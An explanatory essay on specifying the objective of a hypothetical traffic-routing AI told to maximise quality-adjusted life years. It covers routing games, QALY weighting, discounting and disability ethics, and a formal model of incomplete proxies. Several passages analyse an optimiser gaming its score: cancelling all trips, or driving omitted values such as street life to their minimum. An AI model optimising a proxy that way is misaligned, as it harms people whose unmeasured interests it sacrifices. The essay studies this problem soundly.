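# Specifying the objective of a traffic-routing AI that maximises quality of life, and what happens to the values left out

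## The routing system and the instruction it is given

Objective specification means writing down what an automated system should achieve, in terms a computer can calculate. In road traffic the usual objective is to minimise travel time, as when a navigation app looks for the quickest route across town. A city that controlled most of its traffic could instead ask for the routes that most improve people's quality of life. It would then need a formula for quality of life, and anything missing from the formula would carry no weight when the computer chose between streets.

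In an invented case, a city lets one AI system assign routes to most of the vehicles on its roads, with the single instruction to maximise the total number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that the city's people will live. A QALY is one year of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. One advantage of this instruction is that QALYs reflect the harm from crashes, exhaust fumes and late ambulances, which an objective based only on travel time would leave out.

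The system receives the position, speed and destination of each vehicle in the scheme, the state of every traffic light, readings from air monitors, collision reports and health statistics by district. It does not receive the reason for a journey, or any data on what happens on a pavement or in a front garden, unless someone installs an instrument to collect it. It can set a vehicle's route and departure time, change the timing of signals, and open or close a street to through traffic. It cannot build a road, move a school, change the weather or direct drivers who have not joined the scheme.

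Suppose that a lorry breaks down on a main road at a quarter past eight, and the system has to reroute 600 vehicles an hour (the figure, like the city, is invented). Alder Street, a narrow residential street with a fire station at one end, could take them. The system's *objective* is the quantity its builders have set it to maximise or minimise. Here it is total QALYs, so the system predicts the total with and without the diversion and chooses the option with the larger one. The effects on health appear over decades, so nobody can count the QALYs when the decision is made. The engineers have to supply *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about, such as the number of crashes a model predicts on each route or the concentration of exhaust particles outside the houses. The QALY total is itself a proxy for quality of life.

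A *constraint* is a condition that every plan must meet. If the fire station's exit has to stay clear, the program rejects any plan that blocks it, however high the plan scores. An *omitted value* is something people care about that appears in neither the objective nor its constraints. Children play on Alder Street and neighbours talk across it, and 600 vehicles an hour would end both. The score might include some of that loss, for instance through less exercise, if someone has modelled the link. It leaves out the rest, so the program will give up the street life for any gain in predicted QALYs, however small.

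Existing route planners have a simpler task than the city's system. Lorente Martínez's *When Accidents Become Design Choices* describes such a planner as a search through a graph, a map of points and the links between them. Each link has a value, usually its travel time, and the program looks for the chain of links from start to destination with the lowest total. One-way streets, closed roads and a driver's wish to avoid tolls limit which links it may use. The planner treats everyone else's traffic as part of the surroundings. The city's system cannot do that because the routes it gives out make up most of the traffic, so it has to judge them together.

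A system that judges all journeys together can produce a solution that no single driver's planner would. Lorente Martínez points out that the collective optimum might be to remove the traffic altogether, which would eliminate congestion, emissions and crashes but also prevent anyone from travelling. He calls this a trivial solution that dismantles the problem without solving it. A system that controls departure times could move towards it gradually by holding back the journeys that add least to the score. The council can prevent this by requiring every requested journey to take place within, say, half an hour of the requested time. Or it can give journeys credit in the score, but then someone has to decide how many QALYs a visit to a friend is worth.

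### Two roads

Even if every journey is guaranteed, the system must decide who gets the good routes. The economist Arthur Pigou published the standard illustration in 1920. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) reprints the passage. Two roads connect the same start and end. Cart drivers who choose their own road spread out until the trouble of driving is equal on both. But moving a few carts from the first road to the second might greatly ease the journey for those who stay on the first, and hardly slow anyone on the second.

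Later writers added figures to Pigou's example. Suppose the long road takes 60 minutes however many people use it, and the short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. As long as anyone remains on the long road, the short road takes less than 60 minutes, so drivers there have a reason to switch. Everyone ends up on the short road and takes 60 minutes. Transport researchers call this a *user equilibrium*, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing route alone.

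Now let a central system choose the share *x* of drivers who take the short road. The average journey, in minutes, is

60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* · *x*,

which is lowest at *x* = ½. Half the drivers take 30 minutes, the other half take 60, and the average falls from 60 to 45. This is the *system optimum*, the pattern with the best total over all drivers, even if some of them travel longer than others. Drivers do not find it for themselves because each one notices only part of the cost of a choice. Someone who joins the short road spends 60*x* minutes on it, and also slows everyone already there, by another 60*x* minutes in total. The full cost is 120*x*, which equals the long road's 60 minutes exactly when half the drivers are on each.

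With these figures, the change leaves nobody worse off. Drivers on the long road still take 60 minutes, and the other half now take 30. But this depends on the numbers. If the long road takes 70 minutes, drivers left to themselves still all use the short road and take 60 minutes. The average is now lowest when seven drivers in twelve use the short road, taking 35 minutes, and five in twelve use the long road, taking 70. That split cuts the average to just under 50 minutes, but it leaves about 42 per cent of drivers ten minutes worse off than if the city had left them alone, and an instruction to maximise a total does not rule this out.

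How unfair such a pattern is depends on the comparison. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, set out several measures, which give different answers for Pigou's original network at its optimum:

- The slowest route in use against the fastest: 60 over 30, or 2.
- The slowest route in use against the journey at user equilibrium: 60 over 60, or 1, which counts as perfectly fair.
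- The average journey against the fastest: 45 over 30, or 1.5.

Su and colleagues prove that the worst value an optimal pattern can reach is the same on each measure, and that this limit depends on how steeply travel time rises with traffic. The limit is 2 if time rises in proportion to traffic. If time rises with the fourth power of traffic, their formula gives 5, so the pattern with the best total could leave one driver on the road five times as long as another making the same trip.

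A city can set a ceiling on unfairness and seek the lowest total travel time within it, but the resulting traffic depends on how unfairness is measured. On Pigou's roads, if the slowest route can take at most 1.5 times as long as the fastest, two thirds of drivers must use the short road and the average journey is 46.7 minutes. If the same ceiling applies to the ratio of the average journey to the fastest, an even split is allowed and the average stays at 45 minutes. Su and colleagues favour the averaged measure, partly because a single outlier can dominate a worst-case one. That is a reasonable statistical objection, but it is less persuasive to the outlying driver, who still has the longest journey.

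Pigou's remedy was a tax on the crowded road. On the figures above, a toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would produce the even split without anyone assigning routes. According to McDonald, Pigou meant the example to show that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, not to teach a lesson about traffic. The economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge an efficient price anyway, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s. A toll at least lets each driver decide whether the time saved is worth the money, whereas a system that assigns routes makes that decision for them and needs some other basis for choosing who takes the slow road.

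In *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) expect people in free societies to opt out of a routing scheme that makes them worse off so that others gain. They expect traffic then to return to user equilibrium, where drivers choose their own routes. They propose that drivers take turns on the slower routes instead. Three drivers who choose for themselves take five minutes each. Under coordination, two take three minutes and one takes six, which cuts the total from fifteen minutes to twelve. If they rotate the slow route, each driver spends twelve minutes on the road over three days instead of fifteen. In simulations of Barcelona, the method recovered 670 vehicle-hours of delay. The median rotation took 11 days to even out, but 5 per cent took more than 90.

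Taking turns works best for people who make the same trip every day. The scheme ignores how urgent a journey is on a given day, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, so a driver may be assigned the slow route on the morning of a job interview. It also equalises travel times only among drivers with the same start and destination. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulates coordinated fleets on real road networks, using records of taxi demand. It finds that delay also varies between districts, particularly by where trips begin, and that heavier demand widens the gap. It measures fleet performance and does not cover which social groups live in the slow districts.

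All of this concerns only the time of people in vehicles. A total of QALYs also ignores how harm is distributed, and the stakes are higher. If the highest total comes from sending lorries past the same houses every day, it includes no penalty for the same residents breathing the exhaust each time. Rotating the drivers doesn't help the residents of Alder Street, who are at home whoever is driving.

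### Learning from a score

Pigou's two-road problem can be solved with a line of algebra, but for a whole city engineers may turn to reinforcement learning, a method by which a program improves through trial and error. The program takes an action, such as choosing a set of signal timings, in some state of the traffic. A reward function, written by the designers, returns a number for the result. A learning rule then makes the actions that received high numbers more likely in similar states. After many rounds, often in a simulator, the program has a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. Quanta Magazine describes a neural network that learned in this way to beat Atari video games, starting from nothing, with the score as its reward, and found new tricks along the way. Nothing in the procedure refers to the purpose behind the reward. A program also learns most readily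 from rewards that follow soon after its actions, whereas QALYs accrue over decades, so the designers of the city's system would have to base the reward on proxies such as delay and predicted crashes.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned about machines of this kind before they existed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He had in mind checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and practice. Such a program, he argued, may find strategies its makers did not foresee and act faster than they can follow. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared such a machine to magic in stories that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation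 for his son's death. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that trains on war games and wins on points while the nation is destroyed.

A council can switch off a routing system at any time, so the city is not quite in the position Wiener feared most. It is closer to his example of a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The city would also learn of harm late, because traffic changes by the minute, while damage to health or to the life of a street may take years to show up in any figure that reaches the council.

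The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food, drink and relatives turned to gold too. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell's remedy, which is that a machine should treat what people ask for as evidence of what they want, not as the final truth. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell holds that no reward function can include every goal and exception with the right weight, and that designers cannot even know what all the right goals are.

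The city's instruction is a better wish than Midas's, and it is close to something Russell has endorsed. He told Quanta Magazine that he was on the Paris metro in 2014 when it struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense "the aggregate quality of human experience". He then asked how a machine would know what that was. The council has answered with a formula, and what the routing system will protect or give up depends on how that formula measures quality of life.

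## Turning quality of life into a single score

Health economists use the QALY so that a health service with a fixed budget can compare a hip operation with a cancer drug. To calculate one, analysts need a description of a person's health, a number for that description and a count of years.

### From a questionnaire to a weight

The description usually comes from a questionnaire. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the NHS should fund, recommends the EQ-5D-5L. People use it to rate themselves from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems) on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Five answers to each of five questions make 3,125 possible health states.

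Researchers measure how good or bad each health state is by asking members of the public to trade length of life against health, in an interview known as a time trade-off. The interviewer might ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in severe pain followed by death. Someone who answers seven has given that state a weight of 7/10, or 0.7. If someone considers a state worse than death, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in that state and asks again. If the person thinks the whole twenty years would be as good as four years in full health, the state gets a weight of (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6.

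For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 UK adults about 102 of the states and used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest. The study's plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, gives the worst state a weight of −0.567. Problems with anxiety, depression and usual activities lower the weight more than they did in the UK values from the 1990s.

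The weights also depend on the scoring method. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set* compares the new weights with two sets derived from an older version of the questionnaire. The average score over all 3,125 health states is 0.322 with the new weights, and 0.242 and 0.184 with the other two. This average counts rare and common states equally, so it doesn't describe a real population, but the gaps show how far two competent teams could differ in scoring the same patients.

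Because some states have negative weights, a program that maximises total QALYs would count the death of someone in one of those states as a gain. The council could prevent this by making zero the lowest weight, but that would override what people said in the interviews.

### Adding up the years

A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, works through the arithmetic with an invented patient, Helen. Without treatment, she would live three more years at a health weight of 0.61, which makes 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she would live five more years at a weight of 0.97, which makes 4.85 QALYs. Of the 3.02 QALYs she would gain, 1.08 come from better health in the three years she would have had anyway, and 1.94 from the two extra years.

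The city has to make a forecast of this kind for everyone:

total QALYs = Σᵢ Σₜ *s*ᵢₜ *w*ᵢₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *s* is the probability that person *i* is alive in year *t*, and *w* is the weight for that person's expected health. The discount rate, *r*, makes distant years count for less. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, sets it at 1.5 per cent a year for health and 3.5 per cent for most other effects over the first 30 years. A QALY 30 years away counts as 0.64 of one today, compared with 0.36 at the standard rate. The Treasury uses the lower rate for health because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but an extra year of life will not.

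The formula must also specify whose quality of life counts. The Treasury counts UK residents and excludes visitors. If the city copied that rule and counted only its own residents, a commuter from the next town could die on its roads without changing the score.

Leaving discounting aside, a 40-year-old who would have lived another 40 years at an average weight of 0.85 loses 34 QALYs by dying. An 80-year-old with 8 years left at 0.7 loses 5.6. The sum therefore counts the younger person's death about six times as much, and the program would let six such 80-year-olds die (33.6 QALYs) to save one such 40-year-old.

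Discounting narrows the gap, because many of the younger person's years lie far ahead. At 1.5 per cent the losses are 25.4 and 5.2 QALYs, a ratio of just under five. At 3 per cent the ratio would be four. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report to the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a 3 per cent rate for nearly everything, including health. But they would first convert each year's health effects into money, and they accept as a possible default that the money value of health grows by about 2 per cent a year. The net rate is then roughly 1 per cent, and the ratio is 5.2. The Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), the regularly updated list of official values for UK transport schemes, announces a forthcoming change to discount rates, so engineers who use UK values should make the discount rate easy to change.

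Many transport researchers report their results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which measure health lost. *Health and greenhouse gas mitigation benefits of ambitious expansion of cycling, walking*, a study of California, defines them as years of life lost to early death plus years lived with disability. The scale is the reverse of the QALY's. A disability weight of 0 means full health and 1 means a state as bad as death, so a lower total is better.

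An engineer can't turn DALYs into QALYs just by changing the sign, because the weights come from different surveys. The usual DALY calculation also counts a year lost to early death in full, however ill the person was. With the same years left as before, the deaths of the two people above count as 40 and 8 DALYs, a ratio of five instead of six.

### From traffic to QALYs

A health-impact model can convert changes in travel into these units. *Potential of active transport to improve health, reduce healthcare costs* describes one for New Zealand that reports QALYs directly. The researchers first estimate how a change in travel affects physical activity, the distance people cover by each mode of transport, and air pollution. They then use a multi-state life table, which estimates how many people move between health, disease and death each year. It follows everyone who was alive in New Zealand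 in 2011 until death. The researchers calculate the QALYs gained or lost by comparing the results with and without the change in travel.

The California study uses the Integrated Transport and Health Impact Model (ITHIM), which estimates the share of disease cases that would be avoided if people's exposure changed. In its simplest form, if the average risk of heart disease is *R*₀ with today's travel and *R*₁ with the new pattern, the share avoided is 1 − *R*₁/*R*₀. If the new pattern raises the risk, the share is negative and the model adds cases.

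*Health Impact Modelling of Active Travel Visions for England and Wales* sets out the assumptions behind another version of ITHIM. For crashes, the model predicts injuries for each pair of road-user groups, such as cars and pedestrians, from the existing number of injuries, the distance each group travels and the average speed of motor traffic. The relation is non-linear, so doubling the traffic need not double the injuries. For air pollution, the model counts only fine particles (PM2.5) and assumes that cutting road emissions lowers the particles from roads by the same proportion. It measures exercise in MET-hours, which are hours multiplied by the energy an activity uses relative to rest, and assumes that everyone does at least 2.5 of them a week. The benefit of further exercise depends on how active someone already is.

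The crash formula could mislead the city about Alder Street. If parents there respond to the diverted traffic by keeping their children indoors, people will walk less, and the model will predict fewer collisions with pedestrians than it otherwise would. The calculation includes the lost exercise elsewhere but omits the lost play.

None of these three models lists noise among its inputs. *What Is the Best Practice Method for Quantifying the Health and Economic*, a review of studies of walking and cycling, found that ten of them counted activity, injuries and air pollution, and the others only one or two of these. Yet noise can matter a great deal. *Burden of disease caused by local transport in Warsaw, Poland* estimates the following effects in one year:

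| Effect of local transport in Warsaw | DALYs a year |
|---|---|
| Noise | 26,000 lost |
| Air pollution | 25,000 lost |
| Traffic injuries | 6,300 lost |
| Physical activity | 17,000 gained |
| Net effect, after rounding | 41,000 lost |

Without noise, the net loss would fall to about 15,000. But the noise figure is also very uncertain. Annoyance accounts for about half of it, and the researchers put annoyance alone at anywhere from 4,000 to 27,000 DALYs, largely because they are unsure what disability weight to give it. Their 95 per cent interval for the whole city is 19,000 to 62,000.

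The same steps work for a single street. Suppose that the city sends 600 vehicles an hour down Alder Street every weekday. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Effect on Alder Street | Change in a year | QALYs lost per case | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.1 more serious injuries | 2 | 0.2 |
| Air pollution | 0.02 more deaths | 10 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 30 more people severely annoyed | 0.02 | 0.6 |
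| Less physical activity | 40 people less active | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

The air-pollution row assumes 200 residents whose death rate rises from 1 to 1.01 per cent a year because of the exhaust. On these figures, the program would make the diversion permanent if the predicted gain elsewhere were more than 1.2 QALYs a year. If the engineers had borrowed a model that left out noise, a gain of more than 0.6 QALYs a year would be enough.

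### What the sum leaves out

Delay affects the score only when it affects someone's health, as when an ambulance arrives late. A driver who spends an extra half-hour in traffic every day keeps the same health weight unless the delay makes him ill. Access to work and family is treated in much the same way. The EQ-5D includes a question about usual activities, but the transport models change the weights only through disease and injury, so a road closure that separates a grandmother from her grandchildren doesn't change her weight.

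Fairness is missing too, since a plan that takes 10 QALYs from one street has the same total as one that takes 0.1 from each of a hundred streets. Consent is also left out, so the death of a motorcyclist who chose to take a risk counts the same as that of a pedestrian of the same age and health who did not. The formula doesn't include the law either, so an illegal turn lowers the total only if it raises the predicted number of injuries.

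The Treasury also recognises a broader measure that would capture some of this, the wellbeing year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If people on Alder Street become less satisfied with their lives when they stop talking to their neighbours, a survey might detect it. But the WELLBYs would still be added into a total, which would not protect fairness, consent or legality either.

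### Pricing time and lives in money

Official transport appraisal deals with the same problem by pricing each effect of a scheme, including the time it saves. The Treasury defines the value of travel time as what a person or business would pay for a shorter journey, or would need as compensation for a longer one. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change: appraisal data update* explains that the UK figures, which vary with the mode, purpose and length of the trip, come from a national study of 2014 to 2015. Appraisers raise them by 1.5 per cent a year in real terms. They also value reliability, because a journey that takes 40 minutes every day is easier to plan around than one that takes anything from 20 to 60.

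For deaths, US officials use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This is a price for small reductions in risk, not for a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

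The UK equivalent is the value of a prevented fatality, which the Department for Transport publishes in its data book. UK appraisers can also value health directly, in QALYs. In a parliamentary answer, *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), the Treasury minister Lord Livermore gave the official value of a QALY as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. At that value, without discounting, the 40-year-old's death costs £2.38 million and the 80-year-old's £392,000. The value of a prevented fatality is a population average, so it is the same for both deaths.

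US regulators have recently argued about whether age should change the monetary value placed on a life. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had been valuing children's lives at double the adult rate. In February 2026 it withdrew its April 2024 guidance and returned to a single value for all ages. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told it there was "no sound rationale" for its proposed approach.

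NICE's usual threshold is much lower than the Treasury's £70,000. Since April 2026 it has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, though NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000 for very rare diseases. POST explains that the Treasury's figure is an estimate of what a QALY is worth to society, while NICE's reflects the health the NHS could have produced by spending the money on something else. A council converting QALYs into pounds would have to decide which of these it wanted to measure.

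A money total and a QALY total differ most in how they treat time. If an hour is worth £10 (an invented round figure), the £70,000 value of one QALY equals 7,000 hours, or a quarter of an hour, the average saving on Pigou's two roads, for each of 28,000 drivers. An appraiser would accept the loss of one QALY for any larger saving, but the city's system would not accept it for any amount of time, because its score does not include time.

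A monetary value can also include some consequences of an injury that a QALY omits, such as lost output, which is the work that people can no longer do. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the British transport research company TRL, notes that human costs and lost output make up more than two thirds of the official cost of UK road injuries.

The city could not simply give these prices to its program, for two reasons. First, the Treasury warns that its values for deaths, life years and QALYs are population averages and unsuitable for emergencies or rescues. A routing system has to make a rescue decision whenever two ambulances need the same junction. Second, the prices leave out some effects, which appraisers describe in words in a summary table for the decision maker. A minister can read the table and reject the scheme with the best ratio of benefits to costs,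 but the routing system makes choices every few minutes without anyone reading such a table first.

### Disability, age and the law

The bioethicist John Harris has long argued that maximising QALYs discriminates against old people, disabled people and people with rare, expensive diseases. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) sets out Harris's case and some replies. Harris holds that a life has the value that the person living it places on it. A disabled person can want to go on living as much as anyone else, so he thinks they should have the same chance of rescue.

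The arithmetic supports his complaint. If a fatal crash takes forty years of life from a 40-year-old whose health has Helen's untreated weight of 0.61, the loss is 24.4 QALYs. For the 40-year-old at 0.85, the same forty years count as 34. Other things being equal, dangerous traffic would therefore lower the score less on a street where many disabled people live.

Some critics object to the weights themselves. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) points out that the ratings often come from surveys or models rather than individuals' own preferences, and that dignity and independence are hard to quantify. Most people in a time trade-off interview have to imagine the condition they are valuing. One defence is that a public service should follow the values of the public that pays for it, which is why NICE uses weights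 from UK respondents.

The utilitarian defence starts from scarcity. A health service that ignored how long and how well its patients would live after treatment would get less health for its money, and other patients would lose out. Savulescu gives the example of a coastguard who can reach either a lifeboat with one occupant or a lifeboat with five. Harris's principle of giving everyone an equal chance would require tossing a coin. In a survey by Savulescu and his colleagues, 107 out of 109 people preferred to save the five. Anyone choosing the rule without knowing which boat they would be in would also prefer this, since saving the five gives them a five-in-six chance of survival. This is a good argument for counting lives, but it does not support disability weights, because it counts each person equally, disabled or not.

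A better defence of the weights is that they give credit for preventing disability. If a year with paralysis counts exactly as much as a year without it, preventing paralysis adds nothing to the score, and the program has no incentive to avoid crashes that cause it. A single scale cannot reward preventing a disability while counting the years lived with it in full. US analysts have developed an alternative to the single scale, which POST describes as the equal value life year. It counts every year of added life equally, whatever the person's health. The city could use that unit for deaths and ordinary QALYs for injuries, and the deaths of both 40-year-olds would then count as the same loss. The combination is inconsistent, because a year with paralysis counts as a full year when a crash kills someone already paralysed, but as less than a full year when a crash causes the paralysis. Still,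 a council could explain that inconsistency to its residents more easily than why some of their deaths count for less.

NICE keeps the ordinary QALY but multiplies gains for people with severe illnesses by 1.2 or 1.7. Helen's 3.02 QALYs would count as 5.13 if her condition were in the most severe group. According to POST, this weighting only partly addresses the concern about fairness and makes no adjustment for deprivation.

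Harris accepts that age can limit equal treatment. He proposed that people have equal claims until they have had a *fair innings*, a reasonable span of life. He put this at 70 years, though it might now be 80 or 85. With a limit of 80, the 40-year-old in the earlier example still takes priority over the 80-year-old. But a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old have equal claims, whereas a QALY total favours the 20-year-old. Savulescu replies that someone who did not know which of the two they would be would choose to save the 20-year-old, who has about 60 years left, while the 60-year-old has about 20.

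Public opinion does not match either rule. Savulescu and his colleagues found strong support for saving a younger person over an older one even when both would live equally long afterwards, such as a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who each have 20 years left. If the two were equally healthy, saving either would add the same number of QALYs. Savulescu adds that people in East Asian societies do not show this preference for the young.

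Age is easier to defend than disability as a basis for unequal treatment. Anyone who lives long enough will be 40 and later 80, so a rule that favours younger people helps each person early in life and disadvantages them later, whereas not everyone becomes disabled. In traffic planning, counting QALYs can also favour older people. Air-pollution models multiply existing death rates, which are far higher at 80 than at 40. The same exhaust will therefore kill more people on a street of pensioners, and the total loss of QALYs there may be larger even though each death loses fewer of them.

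Governments differ on whether to use QALYs in health decisions. POST cites a 2026 review of 19 high-income countries, 15 of which use them. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act restrict the use of QALYs in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. PIPC's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025), a briefing by a patients' advocacy group, calls for Congress to extend the restrictions to all federal programmes, as the National Council on Disability has recommended.

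The House of Representatives passed a bill of this kind, H.R. 485, in February 2024. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House But Its Vague Ban Against ‘Similar Measures’ Unlikely* reported that the vote followed party lines, and that the bill was unlikely to succeed in the Senate because it would also have barred any "similar measure", a vague phrase. Two representatives introduced a successor, H.R. 3864, in June 2025, with the support of the National Down Syndrome Society. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3864 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. Both bills deal with federal health programmes, so neither would stop a US city from using QALYs to route traffic. A disabled resident might, however, challenge the system under general discrimination law.

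## What an optimiser does with values the score leaves out

Suppose the city has settled its health weights, its discount rate and whose lives count, but its score still covers only health. In another invented case, 6,000 vehicles need to cross a district each day. They can use a motorway with 20,000 people living nearby or a residential street with 500. Engineers estimate that, on either road, every 1,000 vehicles a day reduce each nearby resident's health by 0.0005 QALYs a year.

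| Plan | Calculation | QALYs lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles on the motorway | 6 × 20,000 × 0.0005 | 60 |
| All vehicles on the street | 6 × 500 × 0.0005 | 1.5 |
| No trips | 0 | 0 |

Cancelling the travel gets the best score because the score has no term for the purpose of the trips. This is the trivial solution that Lorente Martínez described. If the council requires the trips to take place, the program fills the street.

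The optimiser also has no reason to compromise, because moving 1,000 vehicles from the motorway to the street saves 9.75 QALYs a year, whether they are the first thousand or the sixth. For the residents, the first few hundred cars might be a nuisance, but somewhere after that the children stop playing outside, which the score doesn't measure.

An obvious fix is to count the drivers' time. Suppose the street adds ten minutes to each journey and each vehicle carries one person. The delay totals 1,000 hours a day, or 62.5 person-years of waking life a year if people are awake for 16 hours a day. Using the street saves 58.5 QALYs, so counting the delay reverses the choice only if an hour of it is as bad as losing about 0.94 hours of waking life. Few drivers would rate time in a slow car as nearly that bad. A QALY also includes time asleep, so one could instead divide the hours by 24. The delay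 is then 41.7 person-years, and counting it reverses the choice only if time spent driving is worse than being dead.

The result is closer when both effects are valued in money. At the £70,000 per QALY and £10 an hour used earlier, the health gain is worth £4.1 million a year and the delay costs £3.65 million, so the comparison still favours the street. The two are equal at £11.22 an hour, so a council that relied on these prices would reverse its decision if the value of time rose by slightly more than £1.22 an hour.

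On these figures, fairness is not a stronger objection than delay. Each street resident loses 0.003 QALYs a year, about one day of healthy life, and each motorway resident would have lost the same, so a rule that protected whoever suffers most would rank the two plans equally. The objection has to rest on other values. One is consent, since people who moved in beside a motorway knew it was there, while people on the street chose somewhere quiet. Another is what residents use the street for, apart from its effect on their health. Residents may also feel that the city built the motorway to keep through traffic away from homes, and that it owes it to them to use the motorway that way.

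A defender of the street route can reasonably reply that many people live beside a motorway because they can't afford to live elsewhere, so they have only weakly consented to it. The 58.5 QALYs are more than the city would lose if one of the 40-year-olds in the earlier example died every year. To outweigh them, street life would have to be worth 0.117 QALYs a year to each of the 500 residents, or about six weeks of healthy life. Even if an hour's delay is only half as bad as losing a waking hour, street life would have to be worth about 20 days of healthy life a year to each of them. The city could also compensate 500 people more easily than 20,000.

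The program's choice is not obviously wrong. Anyone who rejects it must either value street life very highly or hold that the residents have a claim that no total benefit can override, which the council could express as a cap on the street's traffic. But the program would make the same choice even if it saved only a tenth of a QALY.

### A general model

Street life and health compete for the same road space, but only health counts towards the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the general case. It describes the world with *L* numbers, *s*₁ to *s*ₗ, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility, *U*(*s*), rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, so having more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Attribute *i* cannot fall below a floor,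 *b*ᵢ.

A designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The robot then gradually changes the world, moving the proxy towards its highest feasible value.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the room this freed to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

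A floor may be quite tolerable, so this does not yet mean disaster. The second theorem gives the exact condition for disaster. Pick any level of utility, *u*, and consider the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least *u*:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}.

The condition is that this set is *compact* for every *u*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If so, then for any *u*, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute *k*, there is some level *B* such that, whenever the floor *b*ₖ lies below *B*, optimisation takes utility to *u* or lower. The proof has four steps:

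1. Among the feasible states worth at least *u*, find the one with the highest proxy value. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Starting from that state, lower the omitted attribute *k* and use the freed room to raise an attribute in the proxy. This is possible if the floor for *k* is low enough, and it gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value.
3. The new state must be worth less than *u*, because the old one had the highest proxy value of all those worth *u* or more.
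4. The robot pushes the proxy towards its maximum, so it eventually passes the old state's value. Every state with a proxy value that high is worth less than *u*.

Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to *u* or more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely explain compactness as meaning that the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if anyone pushes it too far in any direction. Diminishing returns are the usual reason. An attribute's *sensitivity* is (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises, and tends to zero, as that attribute increases. This result assumes that *U* and *C* are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some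 fixed amount of resource.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, each can be at most 5, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only the first two is highest when each is about 7.1 and the others are zero, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility rises for a while as it optimises the proxy, then drops below where it began.

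The loss in this illustration is limited because the attributes are squared. Pushing one below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, so the robot stops at zero. In the theorem, lowering an attribute keeps loosening *C*, however far the attribute has already fallen.

### Which conditions hold in traffic

The city's score is certainly incomplete, but not everything it omits fits the model. Street life fits because it is an amount that the program can reduce to make room for traffic, whereas fairness describes how gains and losses are shared out, so it has no minimum level or resource use of its own.

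The model also assumes that giving up more of an omitted attribute always frees something the robot can use. In traffic, this is true only until all 6,000 vehicles are on the street. After that, the program gains nothing by making life there worse. Some omitted values improve along with the score. A street with less traffic has cleaner air and is also better to play in, so when the program clears a street to improve health, children benefit even though the score leaves out play. In the two-road case, the 20,000 people near the motorway get quieter gardens, which should be weighed against the loss of street life.

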